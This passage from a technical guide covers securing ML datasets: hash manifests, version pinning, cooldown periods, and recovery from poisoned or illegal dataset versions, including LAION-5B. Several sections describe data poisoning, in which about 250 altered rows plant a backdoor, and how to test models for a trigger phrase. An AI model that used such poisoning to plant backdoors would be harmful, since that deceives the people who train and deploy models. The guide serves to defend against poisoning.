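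The timestamp needs a new signature so often that a program has to make it, so the key must stay on a server connected to the internet. An attacker who steals only that key can prolong a freeze until one of the other files expires, but can't approve altered data. The more serious obstacle for datasets is that research projects end. When the student who ran the server graduates, the timestamp expires and all downloads that require a current one fail. A dataset host could run the service much more reliably for all its datasets, but none of the large hosts appears to do so.

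A user who requests data by hash is safe from a rollback, since the server can't substitute another version. Pinning to a hash doesn't protect against a freeze, because a user whose server hides version 1.1 has no reason to reconsider the pin.

### Hashes in Croissant descriptions

In 2024, MLCommons, a research and industry group, released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The format has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. If hosts filled it in, many datasets would come with a ready-made manifest.

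The Hugging Face Hub creates Croissant descriptions automatically, but their hash field has long contained a link to a discussion on Croissant's issue tracker instead of a hash. The description lists the whole repository as one file, and a Git repository has no single SHA-256 hash. The individual tables appear only as a pattern that matches their file names. The description also refers to the Parquet copies that the Hub makes for its preview, which the Hub replaces whenever the original data change. Kaggle's descriptions have been somewhat better, with an MD5 hash of the dataset's zip archive.

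Anyone can check a particular description after downloading it:

```
grep -oE '"(sha256|md5)": *"[^"]*"' croissant.json
```

A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f, and an MD5 hash has 32 of the same characters. A value in any other format is a placeholder. As with any manifest, a real hash helps only if the user saved it earlier or got it from a different source than the data.

### What governments ask of publishers

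In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations to verify data with hashes when storing or transferring it, to sign each revision and to record changes in a signed append-only ledger. They ask people who compile datasets of web links to attach a hash to every item, the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

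NIST AI 100-2, the 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests a basic protection against hijacked web domains, in which providers publish hashes and users check their downloads against them.

Both documents offer voluntary advice, so a publisher who ignores it breaks no rule unless a contract or regulator requires compliance. A user asking a maintainer for hashes or signatures can still cite the backing of at least six national agencies. But publishing hashes and signing revisions, as the documents advise, doesn't stop a maintainer from reusing the name "v1.0" for a different signed revision.

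### Why maintainers want names that move

Maintainers have good reasons to keep some names movable. If a maintainer corrects 500 labels and publishes the result as version 1.1, users of "latest" get the correction automatically, while people who pinned 1.0 don't. Maintainers can also keep a name such as "v1" pointing to the newest version that works with scripts written for the first one.

This argument is stronger for software than for datasets. A corrected program protects its users the next time they run it, but a model already trained on a dataset doesn't benefit from a correction until someone retrains it.

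Automatic retraining removes that delay. Hugging Face's webhook documentation links to a guide for fine-tuning a new model whenever a dataset changes. Such a system can train a model on 250 poisoned rows as easily as on a correction, without anyone's involvement. A team that uses one should have the webhook open a review request, and start training only after someone has approved the changes.

Maintainers may also need to withdraw data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of about five billion images. The dataset's publishers took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year. A permanent version name shouldn't require keeping such data available, and a maintainer can withdraw a version without putting other data under its name. On GitHub, the owner of an immutable release can delete it but can't reuse its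 tag. Anyone who still requests the deleted release gets an error and has to find out why.

For most datasets, the maintainer can offer names that never move, such as "v1.0" and "v1.1", along with a "latest" name that the README describes as movable. Each time "latest" moves, the maintainer should publish the old and new commit hashes with a list of the changed rows.

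## Updating a pinned dataset and recovering from a bad version

The main drawback of pinning is that a team doesn't get corrections until someone changes the hash. Software developers have argued for years about whether this drawback outweighs the protection, and some measurements support the critics of pinning.

### Does pinning preserve faults?

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) studied 10,000 packages from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm. For each, they wrote a second list of dependencies (the packages a project needs) that pinned every direct dependency. They then simulated what each project would have installed with each list on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

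As expected, the pinned projects were more out of date. They averaged 8.78 outdated direct dependencies, compared with 5.96 without pinning, and 2.70 dependencies with known vulnerabilities, compared with 2.13. More surprisingly, pinning hardly reduced the average number of dependencies through which a malicious update could arrive automatically, from 432 to 428. According to the paper's statistical model, pinning even increases this number in projects with at least 498 dependencies, which made up 26 percent of the GitHub projects.

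There are two reasons for this. First, a project's own pins don't cover its indirect dependencies, and the median GitHub project had 150 of those, compared with 11 direct ones. Second, npm can install several versions of a package side by side. If a project pins a package to version 1.2.0 and another of its dependencies needs at least 1.3.0, npm installs both versions, and each may bring in more floating dependencies.

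The title overstates what the study shows. He and colleagues advise application developers to freeze all direct and indirect dependencies with a lock file, which records the exact version of each. They object to pinning only the direct ones. In their simulation, they pinned each package to the oldest version the project's list allowed and assumed that nobody updated it for a year, which may exaggerate how outdated pinned projects become.

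Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, found a similar drawback among Java projects. More than 60 percent of the projects that used popular libraries had pins that were already out of date at release. About 10 percent of the possible upgrades would have reduced known vulnerabilities, while 3 percent would have introduced new ones. The researchers recommend updating the pins before each release.

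The surprising part of the npm result mostly doesn't apply to datasets, because a dataset commit covers all the files in its repository and no installer adds a second version to resolve a conflict. The exceptions are datasets that are lists of web links and datasets that a script compiles from other datasets. For both kinds, the publisher should record a hash for each source.

A pinned dataset keeps its wrong labels, its private information and any poison discovered since it was pinned. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Sometimes the old data are the right choice, for example when a team wants to compare a new model with last year's on the same questions. But every pin should have a review date, perhaps three months away, and the team should also review it whenever the maintainer announces a problem.

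### Accepting a new version

At each review, the team can go through six steps before it changes the hash:

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State why the team needs the update | Updates that add risk without a benefit | A harmful change in an update the team does need |
| Wait for a set period | Versions that others report or the maintainer withdraws | Faults that nobody notices in that time |
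| Get the row-level diff | Changes that the release note omits, and suspicious patterns | Rows that look correct, and poison in both versions |
| Have a second person approve the new hash | A faulty download, the wrong commit or a hijacked colleague's account | Poison that both people overlook |
| Run a small training or scoring comparison | Broken files and changes with a broad effect | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the tests |
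| Keep the old version | Nothing, but the team can return to it | The effect on models it has already trained |

One sentence is enough for the first step, such as "Version 1.1 corrects 500 labels in the test set, and we report scores on that set." The reviewer can also compare this sentence with the diff. If the team wants the update for its test labels but the diff contains 3,000 altered training rows, someone should find out why.

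### How long to wait

Software developers call the waiting period a cooldown. Woodruff (2025) argued in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that a short delay stops most attacks that arrive through package updates, because people usually discover these attacks quickly.

The best evidence comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a day before adopting each new release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

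Seven days is also the most popular choice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* found it in 64.3 percent of the configurations with a general delay. The study does not cover how well the delay worked.

Both results concern software, and the reconstructed attacks include only those that somebody discovered. He and colleagues cite older research in which malicious packages stayed available for an average of 209 days. The packages in that research probably include many obscure ones that few people installed, and a few very long cases can raise an average far above the median. Accidental faults last much longer. According to *Original Sin of npm* (2026), the median time between the first release with a vulnerability and the vulnerability's publication in a public database is about 71 months.

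Waiting probably helps less with datasets than with software, because poisoned data are harder to notice than malicious software. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. This is a little unfair to software users, since security companies can examine new packages in the meantime, but the objection is stronger for datasets, which may have no such companies checking them. If every team waits and none reads the changes, the delay achieves nothing. A team should therefore use the week to examine the diff and report anything suspicious to the maintainer.

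The delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia gives editors time to correct an article before it enters the published copy. But a dataset commit never changes, so a team that waits a week must then check whether the maintainer has withdrawn the version or published a correction.

The team should count the days from when it first saw the hash, not from the commit's date, because whoever creates a commit can choose its date, as the Trivy attackers did. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports a proposal that every package manager have a setting to ignore releases less than, for example, seven days old. Dataset loaders don't appear to have such a setting, so the reviewer has to enforce the wait.

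Some corrections are too urgent to wait a week, and automatic rules can also block them. For example, the package manager pnpm has an optional rule that rejects releases with weaker evidence of their origin than earlier ones. When Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

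Many developers add exceptions to get past such a block, and Santos-Grueiro advises limiting each exception to an exact version. The rule also blocked axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release of that package. A developer who responded by exempting all of axios would have let in 0.30.4, which an attacker published. A team that skips the waiting period to get an urgent dataset correction should likewise exempt only one commit hash, not everything the maintainer publishes.

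### Approving the hash and testing the data

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) warns that most lock files are too long for anyone to review thoroughly. An attacker can add an entry for an altered package with a matching checksum, and reviewers won't notice. A dataset manifest with thousands of lines has the same problem.

The second person should therefore download the new commit on a different machine, create a manifest from it and compare the two manifests with a program. They should also read their own random sample of the changed rows. Each dataset should be updated in its own code change, because when one change updates five datasets, it is easy to approve them all after looking at one.

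For evaluation data, the small comparison can be as simple as grading saved answers with both answer keys. For training data, the team trains a small model on each version with the same settings. Training starts from random values, so models can differ slightly even when their data is identical, and the team should repeat each run a few times. If three runs on the old version score 80.6, 81.2 and 81.5 percent and three on the new one score 80.9, 81.0 and 81.4, there is no visible difference.

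To save time, the team can train both models on a subset of the data. The subset should include every changed row, in its old form for one model and its new form for the other, plus a random sample of unchanged rows. A random 1 percent of each version would probably show nothing, even if the full dataset produced a working backdoor. If 250 of ten million rows were poisoned, such a sample would contain only two or three of them, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned rows mattered more than their share. Including every changed row exaggerates the influence of the changes, so a difference in the results is a reason to investigate but doesn't predict how the full model will behave.

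Teams could also share their tests. Vikram and colleagues built a prototype that checks a software upgrade with the tests of other projects that use the same library. On average, five additional sets of tests covered almost twice as much of the library's code as one project's tests alone. Research groups that use the same dataset could likewise exchange results, since one group may test a language or topic that another ignores.

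### When the old version has to go

Keeping an old version of a dataset is usually harmless, but keeping LAION-5B would have been wrong and possibly illegal. On December 19, 2023, Stanford researchers reported that 1,008 of its 5.8 billion image links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links (LAION, 2024).

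The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024, more than eight months later. To find the links without opening any images, LAION compared hashes of its images and web addresses with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organizations. It had already computed the image hashes in early 2023 to protect users against the poisoning attacks that Carlini and colleagues described.

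LAION found and removed 2,236 matching links. It calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only material the organizations already knew about. An image they had never seen would not match, nor would a resized copy of a known one.

Users normally benefit from an exact list of the removed rows, but in this case it would have been a directory of illegal images. LAION avoided this by removing far more than the matches. One version of Re-LAION-5B omits about 65 million of the original entries, of which only about one in 29,000 is a match. People with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new list without learning which links led to illegal images.

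Deleting a permanent version prevents other researchers from repeating experiments that used it. Publishers may still have to delete data for legal reasons, or choose to for ethical ones. For example, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION removed all the links, though it could confirm the problem for only some of them.

One compromise is to delete a version's data but keep its record permanently. The publisher never reuses the name, and leaves a notice with the date, the reason, the hash of the old manifest and the name of the replacement. Someone who reads an old paper can still identify which version the paper used. The publisher may also need to delete the hashes of individual records that contain personal information, because anyone could hash a guessed phone number and check whether it was in the dataset.

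Git keeps files in earlier commits even after a new commit removes them, so a script pinned to an earlier commit will still download them. To delete the files, the publisher has to remove them from the repository's history and make sure the host deletes its stored copies, but can only ask other people to delete theirs.

### Finding every run that used a bad version

When a team learns that a version it used is bad, it should first stop any runs that are using it and add its hash to a list of blocked versions that the training script checks. Then it can search its logs for earlier runs. If the team saved the manifest's hash as a tag in MLflow, this code finds the affected runs:

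```python
import mlflow
from mlflow.entities import ViewType

runs = mlflow.search_runs(
    search_all_experiments=True,
    filter_string="tags.reviews_manifest = '6be2...'",  # full hash
    run_view_type=ViewType.ALL)
print(runs[["run_id", "start_time"]])
```

The last option includes runs that someone has deleted from the list, since their models may still be in use.

Searching the logs for only one manifest can miss runs that used the bad file. Suppose an attacker altered the training file and the maintainer corrected a typo in the README a week later. The maintainer's version has a different commit hash and manifest but contains the same bad training file. The team should find every saved manifest that lists the bad file's hash, including older ones in the code repository's history, and search the logs for each of them.

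The start times of the first and last affected runs show how long the team was exposed. The bad data may also have reached the team's other files and models, so someone has to check for tokenized copies, larger datasets that include the bad one, models fine-tuned from an affected model, and training text that an affected model wrote.

Sometimes nobody knows which version is bad, or whether any is. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, there was no bad hash to search for. In such a case, the team has to compare its files with manifests from before the incident.

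### The same runs with two kinds of log

Suppose an intruder moved the name "latest" to a poisoned version of a film-review dataset on June 3. The publisher noticed on June 17, moved the name to a clean version and announced the hash of the poisoned one. Two teams had each trained six models on "latest", on the same dates and on machines with identical caches. Team A's script logged a hash of the files it read, while team B's logged only the name. The hashes are invented and shortened:

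| Run | Start | Team A's log | Team B's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 1 | 52c7 | latest |
| 2 | June 5 | 52c7 | latest |
| 3 | June 9 | 6be2 | latest |
| 4 | June 15 | 6be2 | latest |
| 5 | June 18 | 6be2 | latest |
| 6 | June 19 | d91a | latest |

The poisoned version is 6be2, so team A knows at once that runs 3, 4 and 5 used it. Run 2 started after the attack but read an older, clean copy from the cache. Run 5 started after the correction but read a poisoned copy.

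If team B relied on the dates, it would suspect runs 2, 3 and 4, so it would retrain a clean model and overlook a poisoned one. Because it can't rule out old copies in the cache, it has to treat runs 2 through 6 as possibly affected. It can clear only run 1, which started before the intruder moved the name.

| Question | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs used the poisoned version? | 3, 4 and 5 | Possibly any from 2 to 6 |
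| Is the model from run 5, now in use, affected? | Yes | Unknown |
| When did the first and last affected runs start? | June 9 and June 18 | Unknown |
| Did runs 4 and 5 use the same data? | Yes | Unknown |

Team B can search its machines for remaining copies of the poisoned files. If it finds one, it knows that the machine downloaded the files, but not which runs read them. If it finds none, the machine may still have downloaded them, because someone may have cleared the cache. Neither team can tell from its log whether the poison changed how a model behaves.

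### Isolating copies and repeating evaluations

If the data may be illegal, the team should get legal advice before it copies or moves anything. Otherwise, it should move all copies of the bad version to a place that training scripts can't reach. Copies may remain in download caches, in the loader's converted tables, on shared servers and in backups. The Hugging Face loader's offline fault can also bring a forgotten cached copy back into use. One copy with restricted access is worth keeping for the investigation.

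If the bad version was an evaluation set, the team should regrade the saved answers with a correct answer key, or rerun the evaluation if the questions changed. It should then correct any published scores. If the bad version was training data, the team should test the affected models on evaluation data with known hashes and compare them with the last model trained on clean data.

Ordinary benchmarks may miss a narrow change, so some of the tests should be based on the diff. For instance, if 250 altered reviews contain the same unusual phrase, the team can insert that phrase into several hundred negative reviews and count how often the affected and clean models each call them positive. A large difference would be strong evidence of a backdoor. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, because the real trigger may be something else.

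### Deciding whether to retrain

If the bad rows were an accident, the model may not need retraining. A few hundred random label errors among ten million reviews are unlikely to matter, and a note in the model's documentation may be enough. If someone altered the rows on purpose, they probably chose them for their effect on the model, so the team should replace any model with an important use, even if it showed no problems in testing.

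Repeating fine-tuning with clean data often takes less work than investigating the old model. Pretraining can cost far more, so a team may hope to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through the run. The checkpoint is clean only if it was saved before the model first trained on a bad row. If 250 bad rows were spread at random over the whole run, the first would appear on average 1/251 (0.4 percent) of the way through, so almost any checkpoint would be affected. A checkpoint is much more useful if the bad dataset was introduced at a late stage of training.

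Further training on clean data takes less compute but is less certain to remove a backdoor. It weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in their experiments, but a team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the backdoor is gone.

A model trained on illegal data may have to be withdrawn even if it behaves normally. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". PetaPixel also mentions that the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, though it isn't clear that the recommendation was the reason.

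Removing a model from a website doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A team that has published an affected model should therefore tell its users and publish the hashes of the bad dataset version and the model files, so that users can search their own logs for them.
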